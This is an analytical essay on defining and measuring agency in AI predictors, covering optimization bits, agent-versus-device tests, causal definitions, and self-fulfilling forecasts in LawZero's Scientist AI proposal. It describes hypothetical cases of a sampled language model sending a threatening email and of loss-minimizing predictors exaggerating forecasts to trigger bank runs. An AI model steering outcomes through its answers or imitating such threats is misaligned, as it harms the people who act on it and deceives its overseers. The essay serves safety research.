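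A policy scores highly when its goal is short to state but hard to achieve. Winning at Go is such a goal, though one game may not be enough to show it. Suppose the rules and the winning condition take 1,000 bits to write down. By Bengio's count, a single won game contributes only 664 bits, so "this player wants to win" is not yet a better account of the moves than a plain list of them. A second win along a different line of play would bring the total to over 1,300 bits, enough to make the goal the better account.

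In Kosoy's preferred variant, a policy's score cannot exceed the length of the shortest program for it by more than a small constant. Kosoy therefore interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. A ten-megabyte Go program could score at most about 80 million bits, however many positions it handles. A long table of coin tosses takes many bits to describe, but hardly any of them contribute to agency. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, has an infinite score. Kosoy also conjectures that a random process cannot be expected to generate policies that score much higher than the length of the process's own description, which would mean that high scores seldom arise by chance.

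The measure is hard to apply to a predictor because the utility function covers only what the policy observes and does, a restriction Kosoy lists among the open problems of the approach. A stateless predictor observes one question and returns one number, while a goal such as getting a dam built concerns events outside that exchange. Scoring the predictor for such a goal therefore first requires a model of how people act on its answers.

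### The same behavior at 2 bits and at 20

Every score in this section depends on a reference distribution, the probability distribution that the random alternatives are drawn from. The definition of agency as robust success doesn't specify which one to use.

Suppose a property company applies to a bank for loans on twenty linked projects, and the bank asks a predictor how likely each loan is to be repaid. Each estimate is somewhat too high or too low. The company gets the loans only if all twenty estimates are too high, and they are. How many bits did it take to make them all too high?

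One answer assumes that the errors are independent and that each is equally likely to be too high or too low. The probability that all twenty are too high is then 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The predictor scores 20 bits, and the bank might well suspect that something in the predictor favors the company.

A different distribution allows for a common cause. In half of the alternative predictors, all the errors lean the same way, and a coin decides which way. In the other half, they are independent as before. The probability that all twenty are too high is now

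½ × ½ + ½ × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.2500005,

and the score is 2.00 bits. The table of answers is the same, and so is its effect on the bank. The other 18 bits came from the assumption that the errors had nothing to do with one another. If the predictor learned from records of a property boom, that assumption is plainly wrong, and the lower score is the better guide.

The observer's prior beliefs do not work as the reference distribution, as Abram Demski explains in a passage quoted in a comment on *Optimisation Measures* (2023). He uses Yudkowsky's example of a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but confidently predicts the arrival. The friend scores highly if the trip is compared with a drive that takes a random turn at every intersection, but the visitor never believed in such a drive. He expected his friend to reach the airport by one route or another,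 so the arrival scores almost no bits relative to his actual beliefs. To get the intended baseline, he has to forget that the friend is an agent while remembering everything else, which requires already knowing where the agent is. Demski concludes that the measure is better for checking agents one has already located than for finding them. This seriously limits its use in work on predictors, where the purpose is to find out whether there is an agent at all.

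### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to compare everything with one default. The safety filter that Bengio and colleagues propose does this, with releasing no answer as the default. This comparison doesn't require imagining a random predictor, but it measures only how much releasing an answer changes the chance of harm, not how many other predictors would have had the same effect.

Another approach is to write down what a good measure should satisfy and look for one that does. *Optimisation Measures* tries this for goals that come with a utility function. Its formal requirements are that

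- the score changes smoothly;
- the score does not depend on the units or the zero point of the utility;
- an action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero;
- an action with higher expected utility scores higher;
- a gamble between two actions scores the average of their scores.

The essay proves that any measure meeting all of these requirements is expected utility, shifted and rescaled. Such a measure would add little to the utility function, so an interesting measure probably has to violate at least one requirement.

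Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over the outcomes that an action might produce, violates several of them. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4 points and are equally likely by default. An action that always yields 3 points scores 0.58 bits. An action that yields 0 or 4 points with equal chance scores higher, at 0.79 bits, even though it averages only 2 points. This happens because the measure uses only the order of the outcomes, not the distances between them.

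Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which the same essay presents, gives up the requirement about gambles. It measures the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would produce an expected result at least as good. The disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a goal that either happens or doesn't, with a default chance s and an achieved chance t above s, it comes to

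s log₂ (s/t) + (1 − s) log₂ [(1 − s)/(1 − t)].

With a default chance of one half, the two measures compare as follows.

| Chance of success achieved | Yudkowsky's measure, averaged | Garrabrant's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 bits | 0 bits |
| 75% | 0.75 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 99% | 0.99 bits | 2.33 bits |
| 100% | 1.00 bits | infinite |

Garrabrant's measure assigns no score to leaving things as they were and a very high one to removing the last chance of failure, which suits a definition of agency based on reliability. However, one can no longer score individual outcomes and average them. The measure also still needs the default distribution, so the bank's predictor would be as ambiguous as before.

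Kosoy's measure reduces the arbitrariness the most. Drawing random programs requires a choice of programming language, but switching to another universal language changes the score by at most a constant that is the same for all policies. A constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a policy that scores millions, but it could determine whether the bank scores 2 or 20. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because there is also no general procedure for calculating the length of the shortest program for something. Kosoy expects to eventually replace these lengths with versions that account for limited computing power.

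A more practical choice is a distribution that exists in the world, such as the initialization distribution that Bengio and colleagues use. Engineers can sample from it, so they could easily settle a dispute about a share of one in a thousand by drawing and testing enough networks. A share like 10⁻²⁰⁰ is far too small to measure by sampling, so anyone who asserts one has to derive it from assumptions about how a network's answers vary together. In the bank's case, those assumptions accounted for 18 of the 20 bits.

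## Rival definitions, tested on the same cases

One way to define agency is to count how few alternatives do as well as a system. Other definitions depend on what best explains the system's behavior, how it would respond if the world changed, what abilities it has, or how it works inside. Applying these definitions to four systems shows where their results differ.

- A weather model estimates the chance of frost each night in a region that grows oranges. Its errors are too high as often as too low, whatever anyone has bet on the result.
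- A human forecaster publishes figures for the same region. A higher chance of frost raises the price of orange juice, which she trades. On some days she holds contracts that gain if the price rises, on others contracts that gain if it falls, and she shades her figure to suit. She judges how traders will react and keeps the shading too small to attract suspicion.
- A lookup table lists the figure she would publish for every combination of weather data, market news and contracts held. Each morning a clerk finds the right row and publishes the figure in her place.
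- A chess network takes a position and returns the probability of each move that a particular master might make. It is very accurate.

### Agency as the best explanation of behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tied agency to how we explain a system. We take what he called the physical stance when we predict a falling stone from the laws of physics, and the intentional stance when we predict something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground does not help much, because we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. For an animal, the intentional stance usually works better.

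Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. They compare two models of the same record of inputs and outputs. The device model treats the system as a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. The agent model assumes that the system usually takes the best action for some goal and sometimes slips. Each model averages over all the rules or goals it allows. If both start with a prior probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

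P(agent | behavior) = G / (G + D),

where G is the probability that the agent model assigned to the observed outputs, and D is the probability that the device model assigned to them.

"Agents and Devices" tested its definition on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The agent model allowed four goals, one for each balloon. The device model chose each move from the last move and whatever was in front of the triangle, which allows about 280 trillion rules. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they were over 100 million to 1 in favor of a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. When the method allowed occasional changes of goal, it also classified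 as an agent a triangle that set off toward one balloon and then turned to another.

The thermostat is a borderline case because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally long. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is a clearer case. It can play well without searching ahead, but "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of its weights. The result also depends on how one weights the possible goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes weighting them all equally or giving less weight to goals with longer descriptions.

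Without some such restriction, everything has a goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved a precise version of this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They interpret a system by attributing to it an imagined environment, which includes what the system supposedly believes and a signal for success. An interpretation is permissible if the system's behavior gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. Every system has a permissible interpretation. For every deterministic system, there is also an imagined environment in which its behavior is the only optimal one, because any departure from that behavior rules out success forever. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such interpretations are often useful, but they acknowledge that their framework does not yet include a way to rank them.

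Their work also shows why it is risky to infer a goal-seeker's beliefs from its actions. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an agent has already succeeded and is now in environment X, and a 10% chance that it has failed and is in environment Y. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in, and each calls for a different action. Since it needs only one success, it should act as if it were certainly in Y. An observer might conclude that the agent was sure of being in Y, although the correct posterior probability of Y is only 10%.

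MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a graded measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It requires a causal model that specifies the system's decisions and the outcome it might be aiming at. For every achievable level of success, one finds the most random policy that reaches that level. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's behavior than a uniform guess does. For one decision among n options, it is

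MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[log₂ π′(d | s) + log₂ n],

where s is the situation, d is the option that the system actually takes, and π′ ranges over those most random policies. If a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and always goes toward it, its score is 1 bit. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, its score is 0.28 bits.

The forecaster's choice to shade up or down has the same form, with contracts in place of cheese. If she always shades toward her own profit, she scores 1 bit per forecast. The weather model's errors don't depend on the contracts, so it scores zero for that goal.

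Harder goals give stronger evidence, as they did with bits of optimization. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues calculated a score of 37.8 for the best policy when the goal was a single square, but only 16.8 when the goal covered three squares. They also proved that a system scores zero for anything it cannot affect, and that a system that can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one scores at least as high for the nearer one. An investigator who suspects a long-term plan can therefore look for evidence in its early stages.

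The measure depends heavily on the choice of outcome. A system with an unsuspected goal may score close to zero because nobody measured the outcome it aims for.

### Agency as a response to changed consequences

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example against definitions that consider only what a system actually does. The rock would not grow if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change the price if customers reacted differently. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

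This test catches errors that the maximum-entropy measure misses. Suppose a frost model has a faulty sensor and always errs upward. It scores a full bit for the goal of raising the price of orange juice, because that is the best policy for that goal. If the market changed so that high frost forecasts lowered the price, the faulty model would still err upward, but a forecaster who wanted a high price would start lowering her forecasts once she noticed. MacDermott and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest that measuring behavior under such changes could separate true goals from spurious ones.

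Formally, Kenton and colleagues distinguish ordinary variables, such as the forecast, the price and the profit, from the mechanisms that determine how each depends on the others. The forecaster's rule for shading is a mechanism, and it responds to the mechanism linking forecasts to prices. Two more experiments show that she shades her figures for the sake of their consequences. If we fix her profit in advance, she stops responding to how forecasts move the price, so the price was only a means to profit. If we fix the price so that forecasts cannot move it, she stops responding to how her contracts pay out.

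Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on whether one includes the process that made it. A thermostat will not adapt if someone replaces its heater with a cooler, so by itself it is not an agent. But engineers who knew about the cooler would have designed a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same applies to most networks trained by trial and error, whose weights no longer change after training. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

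Their analysis of a content recommender shows how such influence can arise unintentionally. Earlier researchers had proposed removing the incentive to manipulate users by rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. But if engineers build that model from past users' clicks, a change in how people react to content will change the predictions and therefore the recommendations. On this definition, the recommender may still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

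MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition of a mechanism is unclear. One can draw the mouse's situation with or without separate mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent in only one of the drawings. Kenton and colleagues accept that leaving a variable out of the model can similarly change which of the others count as decisions or goals.

### Agency as a combination of abilities

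In the 2025 plan for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues break agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Intelligence covers its knowledge and its ability to learn and reason. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else equal. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. The plan limits affordances and tries to eliminate goal-directedness while leaving intelligence as high as possible.

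For the forecaster, "all else equal" means equal expected accuracy. If her honest estimate is 50%, publishing 55% and publishing 45% have the same expected log loss, so accuracy gives her no reason to choose between them. If she publishes 55% whenever her contracts gain from a rise and 45% whenever they gain from a fall, she has a preference about the price. Bengio and colleagues later formalized this idea as a symmetry, under which swapping equally probable futures should leave a predictor's answers unchanged.

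The 2025 paper classifies a chess program as goal-directed, because it prefers winning to losing, and a language model that has learned only to match the distribution of human text as not goal-directed, though further training usually gives it goals. By the same reasoning, the chess network that has learned only to match the master's moves has no preference about who wins.

The paper also argues that a goal-directed system needs a persistent state to keep track of its goal, but "persistent state" could mean either a memory that changes or contents that stay fixed. The lookup table has no memory of earlier mornings, but its fixed rows can still hold a preference, since they favor the forecaster's profit every time the clerk consults them. Statelessness does help against plans that require remembering earlier answers, which is the more modest benefit Bengio and colleagues describe in the 2026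 paper.

### Agency as inner structure

A structural definition requires an agent to work in a particular way. For example, it might have to represent the world, predict the results of possible actions, and choose an action by comparing those results with a goal. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, uses the term "agent structure problem" for the question of whether agent-like behavior implies such a structure. The lookup table is the obvious counterexample, because it behaves like the forecaster but finding a row involves no prediction or comparison.

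The table's size weakens the counterexample. If each morning's data consisted of 20 yes-or-no facts, the table would need about a million rows, which would fit on a laptop. With 300 such facts, it would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A network that gave the forecaster's answers in all those cases would have to compute them by some shorter method. Planning for profit is one such method, but a large collection of rules of thumb might also work. If a compact system succeeds across many cases, that is therefore evidence of agent-like structure, but not proof.

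*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) supports part of this inference. Its proof treats the agent as a black box that returns the best decision for any version of its environment. One can blend two versions in different proportions, find the blend at which the best decision switches, and use such switching points to work out the probabilities that govern the environment. A system that still chooses well after enough different changes to its environment must therefore contain information about causes and effects. But the method uses only the system's decisions and would work equally well on a sufficiently large lookup table, so the result does not show how a robust system computes its choices.

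### The verdicts compared

The table adds robust goal achievement, the definition from Bengio's talk. Most of the verdicts are inferences from the definitions, since the works discuss only cases similar to these.

| Definition | Weather model | Forecaster | Lookup table | Chess network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust goal achievement | No | Yes | Yes | Only if someone plays its moves |
| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | Yes, if accuracy counts as a goal | Yes | Yes | Yes, if accuracy or winning counts as a goal |
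| Some permissible interpretation (McGregor and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum-entropy measure, for profit or winning | No | Yes | Yes | Only if someone plays its moves |
| Response to changed consequences | No | Yes | No, unless news of the change is an input | No |
| Three components | No | Yes | Has a preference but no intelligence | No |
| Inner structure | No | Yes | No | Unknown |

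The disagreement about the weather model comes from treating accuracy as a goal. "It wants to give accurate forecasts" is much shorter than the model's code, so an observer who already knows a lot about the weather may find it the better explanation. The maximum-entropy measure would also give the model a high score if the chosen outcome were its own log loss. Kenton and colleagues classify as an agent a "critic", a part of some AI systems whose only function is to estimate future reward accurately. On their definition, a weather model together with its training process is also an agent, because changing the loss would change the model.

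Whether this kind of goal matters depends on what the forecasts can affect. If a system seeks accuracy about events that its own forecasts influence, it could improve its accuracy by making those events easier to predict. Knowing that a predictor aims at accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether it is safe.

Definitions based only on behavior have to treat the forecaster and the lookup table alike. The causal definition doesn't clearly separate them either. The table stays the same when the market changes, but its rows include market news. If the morning's news reports that high frost forecasts now lower the price, the clerk will find a row with the forecaster's answer to that situation. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because humans can be told about such changes. We could say that the table's rule stays fixed and only its input changes, but we could also describe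 the forecaster as a fixed function of everything she has seen and heard.

Traders lose the same money whether a person or a table produced the figure. Anyone deciding whether to release the table's answers should therefore use a behavioral definition, because the other definitions might lead them to approve a harmful system. Inner structure matters in situations the table does not cover, because the forecaster can invent a new way to profit and the clerk has no row to look up.

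The verdict on the chess network depends on what people do with its output. While it only prints probabilities in a study room, it cannot affect any game and scores zero for winning. If someone plays its most probable moves in a tournament, it will win many games and score highly, even though its weights are the same. We can still distinguish it from a program that aims to win by testing both on positions where the master usually blunders. An accurate predictor will give the blunder a high probability, while the other program will avoid it. We don't know whether the network meets the structural definition, because accurate prediction might require it to imitate the master's search for good moves. Finding such a search in its weights would not show that the network itself aims to win.

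### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Several of these verdicts change with the choice of inputs, outcomes or boundaries. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is true of agency in general. The paper starts from a common definition with four conditions and argues that judging each one requires a choice the system does not determine. It calls the set of choices a reference frame.

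An agent must have a boundary, but it can be unclear where to draw it. If a person is holding a stick, to use the physicist Niels Bohr's example, we might count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The agent must also be the source of its own actions, and Kenton and colleagues concede that their way of finding this source depends on which variables we include. It must have a goal, but one could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A utility function that is zero everywhere fits any behavior, so we need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful. Finally, an agent must adapt, but whether a fixed rule adapts depends on whether we count any change in its output or only a change in the rule, which is the same difficulty the lookup table raised.

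Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. They acknowledge that they have neither formally defined a frame nor proved the claim. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It criticizes MacDermott and colleagues' definition on conceptual and technical grounds. It also argues that looking for goals inside a network doesn't solve the problem, because one still has to decide what counts as a goal. It recommends simulating many interacting systems to study how goal-directed behavior emerges.

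Someone who believes in an absolute notion of agency can reply that a quantity can depend on a frame without being subjective. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer. Likewise, once we specify the decision, the outcome and the baseline, the forecaster's score of 1 bit is a fact about her. This is a good reply, but the analogy is incomplete because physics has rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has found similar rules for agency.

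A defender can also deny that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose frames by their power to predict or explain. Attributing a goal to the rock adds nothing to what we can already predict from physics, but knowing that the forecaster wants profit lets us predict what she will do in markets she has never traded in. But predictive power depends partly on the observer. Someone who could simulate every cell in the forecaster's brain could predict her behavior without mentioning profit. The defender could answer that her behavior would still have a short description in terms of profit, even if no one needed it. Kosoy's measure follows this approach.

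A more cautious defender could call a system an agent only if it qualifies in every reasonable frame. The forecaster would qualify, since all seven definitions in the table count her as an agent. People would still have to choose which frames are reasonable, but that leaves much less room for disagreement than allowing any frame.

The safety question fixes part of the frame by specifying a harm, a group of people who might act on the predictor's answers, and a default in which nobody releases an answer. Whether the predictor makes the harm more likely is then a factual question, even for people who disagree about the word "agent". Anyone estimating what share of predictors is goal-directed has to make these choices before counting. If any goal and any imagined environment were allowed, every deterministic predictor would count as goal-directed under McGregor and colleagues' theorem, and the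 share would be 100%.

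## Predicting agents and steering outcomes

A predictor only returns numbers, so it could pursue a goal only through what people or programs do with them. A program can sample words from a text predictor and so reproduce the aims of the people who wrote the text. People can act on a forecast in a way that makes it come true. A safety check can let a harmful action through because the predictor underestimated the danger.

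### Forecasting a goal and having one

Suppose the owner of a warehouse asks a predictor how likely a burglar is to try the back door on Friday. A good answer depends on what the burglar wants, what he knows about the guards and how he plans. If he loses interest in the warehouse, the probability should fall. Accounting for the burglar's goals doesn't give the predictor a goal of its own about the burglary. A predictor working toward the burglary might give a low figure because low figures send the guards home, and it would give a high one if high figures had that effect instead.

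The 2026 proposal by Bengio and colleagues depends on this distinction. An honest predictor can model plans, lies and even the effects of its own published answers without choosing any answer for its effects. But a single answer is rarely enough to tell which kind of predictor produced it, since the low figure for Friday might also be correct. Changing how the guards respond is a better but imperfect test. If the burglar watches the guards, their response changes the true chance of a burglary, so an honest forecast must change too.

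### Imitating the people who wrote the text

A program turns a language model into a chatbot by drawing a word according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the model on the new text to draw the next word. Suppose the text so far is an email exchange in which an employee who is about to lose his job has found something embarrassing about his boss. An accurate model will give some probability to a threatening reply, because people write such replies. If the program draws and sends that reply, it has made a threat.

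This can happen even if every probability is correct. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scientist AI* that a model sampled in this way often behaves like an agent because humans are agents. The words already sampled also become part of the context, so once the text portrays a schemer, accurate predictions continue the scheme. Another sample from the same starting point might portray someone who apologizes and leaves.

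### Does acting make a worse predictor?

Companies usually train these models further so that they behave like one consistent assistant. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) examines how this affects prediction. It compares two families of language models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions trained further by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. The further-trained versions were worse at predicting text from nine collections, including chat data of the kind this training is meant to capture. Training both kinds of model on the test material did not close the gap.

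The further-trained models had become very good at predicting their own text. When continuing it, they gave their top choice for the next token (a word or part of one) an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the original models. Li and colleagues also drew 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, and the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in an average of 60 of its 100 answers. They think these repeated passages work like an outline. They argue that to plan, an agent has to make its own future predictable, while a predictor of arbitrary text has to preserve all the uncertainty in it, so a model with fixed capacity would have to give up some of one ability to gain the other.

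Later results don't support a general rule that high predictive accuracy is evidence against agency, though such a rule would be reassuring. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how its software environment would respond to its actions. Its prediction accuracy on command-line tasks rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, and it also became a better agent. In its written reasoning, it forecast the result of a step before taking it and dropped steps that would fail.

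In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether better prediction causes such gains. They trained a small language model on a text game about household chores. They rewarded one version for predicting what the game would show next, another for matching an observation from an unrelated moment, and a third by coin toss.

| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 64 |
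|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% |
| True observations | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% |
| Coin tosses | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% |

The model trained on mismatched observations predicted far worse than the untrained one but completed three times as many chores. When the game stopped listing the permitted actions, this model even outperformed the one trained on true observations, 14.52% to 8.95%. All the trained versions compared more options and repeated themselves less, which probably explains much of the gain. A before-and-after comparison like the one in *Qwen-AgentWorld* can't separate this effect from better prediction. Training can evidently improve predictive accuracy and skill at acting together or separately, so a predictor's accuracy is weak evidence about whether it has goals.

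### Recording who said what

LawZero's proposed remedy for imitation is contextualization, which changes the training records. A contextualized dataset states a claim as fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or something proven. It records everything else as a communication act, meaning that a certain source said a certain thing at a certain time. For example, it would not state as fact that the Sun revolves around the Earth, which is false, but it could record that Ptolemy wrote something to that effect, which is true.

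Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with pages claiming that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on them would learn to repeat the claim. A predictor trained on contextualized records would learn more about the people who write such pages, but its estimate of the Earth's shape would change little. It would likewise treat the employee's threat as an event to explain rather than an example to imitate.

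Outside science and mathematics, though, nearly all records are communication acts, so the predictor would rarely see the factual form that people are supposed to use when they question it. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that, during training, the candidate explanations for why someone said x always include "x is true". If three newspapers report that a bridge is closed and traffic on the next bridge doubles, the closure explains all four records at once. They expect training to favor such shared facts because a single fact can explain several records.

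They present this as an assumption that needs testing, for instance by checking that a claim and a report of that claim get suitably different answers, and that paraphrases get the same answer. The hardest cases will be errors that almost everyone shares. In those cases, "most experts believe x" explains the records about as well as "x is true", so the factual form could come to mean "what a well-informed person would say" without anyone noticing.

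Contextualization also doesn't prevent deliberate imitation. Bengio and colleagues point out that one can recover ordinary next-word probabilities by asking how likely a given text is to continue with each word. A program could then draw words from those probabilities and produce the threatening email. For public use, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest allowing only questions in the factual form and refusing questions about what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a certain drug. That would also rule out many harmless questions, since much of what people want to know concerns other people.

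### Forecasts that make themselves true

Forecasts can steer events even when nobody uses the predictor to generate text. Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the published figure is below 50%, depositors leave their money in the bank, and the chance of failure is 5%. If the figure is 50% or higher, many depositors withdraw their savings, and the chance of failure is 80%. This is an example of performative prediction, in which publishing a forecast changes the chance of the event it forecasts.

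Two forecasts are correct once published, 0.05 and 0.80. Each is a fixed point, meaning that the chance it produces equals the chance it states. Their expected log losses, using natural logarithms and therefore measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), are

−0.05 ln 0.05 − 0.95 ln 0.95 ≈ 0.20

−0.80 ln 0.80 − 0.20 ln 0.20 ≈ 0.50.

A predictor that optimizes the accuracy of its published forecasts will therefore answer 0.05, and the bank will probably survive. This good outcome is luck, because log loss is lowest when the outcome is nearly certain, whether or not it is good. If a weaker bank has a 20% chance of failing when depositors stay calm and a 99% chance when they panic, the losses are 0.50 and 0.06, and the same predictor will start the panic. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, mentions the worst case, that a dead human is more predictable than a live one.

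With chances of 5% and 95%, both forecasts have an expected loss of 0.20, so the choice between them has to depend on something other than accuracy, such as a rounding error, an accidental feature of the weights, a rule in the surrounding code or a preference about banks. A predictor with such a preference could act on it here without losing accuracy.

In the early 2010s, people on online AI safety forums argued about whether a predictor would steer outcomes. Some reasoned that a powerful enough predictor would include its own answers in its model of the world, and would therefore select answers that came true once people heard them. Skeptics replied that Bayes' rule doesn't involve searching through possible answers, and that a self-referential question is incomplete because it may have several consistent answers or none. They were right that self-reference doesn't by itself create a goal.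 But a predictor that people use still has to return some number, so something else has to determine which one it returns.

Hudson lists several ways a predictor could come to favor predictable outcomes. It might search for the answer with the best expected score, or carry over habits from historical data to a setting where its answers affect what happens. Selection could also favor such predictors, for instance if companies kept whichever models had the best forecasting record, or developers might use a training method other than gradient descent. Bengio and colleagues try to keep training from directly rewarding this preference by forbidding any training signal that depends on the consequences of the predictor's answers.

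### When the best-scoring forecast is false

The depositors in the example react only to whether the figure reaches 0.5. If they react more gradually, a predictor that optimizes its score will usually exaggerate. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which publishing p makes the chance of a bank run

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The self-confirming forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under log loss, 0.1 and 0.9 have the same loss, but the formula gives lower losses for two forecasts that are not self-confirming.

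| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.302 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.252 |

Publishing a forecast of about 0.97 gives the lowest loss. This overstates the resulting chance of a bank run, which is 0.94, but the exaggeration makes the run more certain, and the gain in predictability outweighs the added loss from the small error. A predictor that minimizes loss therefore has a reason to cause a bank run, even though the two honest forecasts tie with each other.

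Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, even when only one self-confirming forecast exists. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming. In their simulations with a different scoring rule, forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. If forecasts have only limited influence, one can design a scoring rule that makes the error arbitrarily small for yes-or-no questions, but not for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

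These results apply to a predictor that takes its own influence into account when it maximizes its score. Oesterheld and colleagues also studied forecasters that refit themselves to whatever happened after their last forecast, as if their forecasts had no effect. When these forecasters converge, they do so at or near a self-confirming forecast. They have no incentive to exaggerate, but if there are several self-confirming forecasts, their starting point can affect which one they reach.

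Sometimes a predictor cannot give an honest forecast, because the forecast changes the probability it is meant to report. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of a certain type die 90% of the time without extra care and 20% of the time with it. Any forecast up to 70% is therefore too low, and any higher forecast is too high. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which is as close to 90% as the predictor can get without triggering the care that would save most of these patients.

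### Asking what would happen under a given answer

One remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a question-answering AI whose answers are occasionally erased at random before anyone sees them. An automatic system later scores the erased answers against what happened. The AI gets no reward for answers that people read, so its best strategy is to state what will happen if nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this setup as two parallel worlds. The score depends only on the world without a reader, so the AI has no incentive to influence the actual one.

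The main drawback is that the answer may be wrong if people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast, the network learned to forecast 6, and the company then earned 7.8. The only published forecast that would have come true was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones.

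Learning is also slow, because only erased answers provide feedback. When an answer is erased, people must find out the truth without it, so asking whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment anyway. They also must not ask a second AI the same question, or the first AI's answer may describe a world shaped by the second. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning, so real users never lose an answer.

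In the intensive care unit, the doctors need a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. It would put the risk of death at 90%, the patients would get extra care, and only 20% would die. The forecast would turn out false because it prompted the extra care. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the same point about warnings in general, which ought to be self-negating prophecies.

LawZero proposes asking the predictor what would happen if it gave a particular answer. For the first bank, the question becomes "If you were to answer q, how likely would the bank be to fail?" The correct reply is 0.05 for every q below 0.5 and 0.80 for every other q. Each question has only one correct reply, so the predictor has no choice to make. Ordinary code can then search for values of q where the reply equals q.

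In the formal version by Bengio and colleagues, q is an intervention, meaning we suppose that someone has set the answer to q from outside. This matters because a real forecast of 0.80 is usually a sign that the bank was already in trouble. The predictor must work out how depositors would react to the figure without treating it as evidence about the bank's past. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that answering such questions accurately is an open problem. Historical records don't show what would have happened if a different forecast had been published. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small, deliberately arranged cases in which forecasts affect results.

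The code still has to pick between 0.05 and 0.80. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that makes the weakest claim about the future. If that means the more uncertain forecast, the code would publish 0.80 and start a run on the bank. Bengio and colleagues allow the code to pick the forecast with the lower estimated risk of harm, as long as the rule is explicit and can be audited. Their approach seems better, since a rule that ignores consequences can still cause harm.

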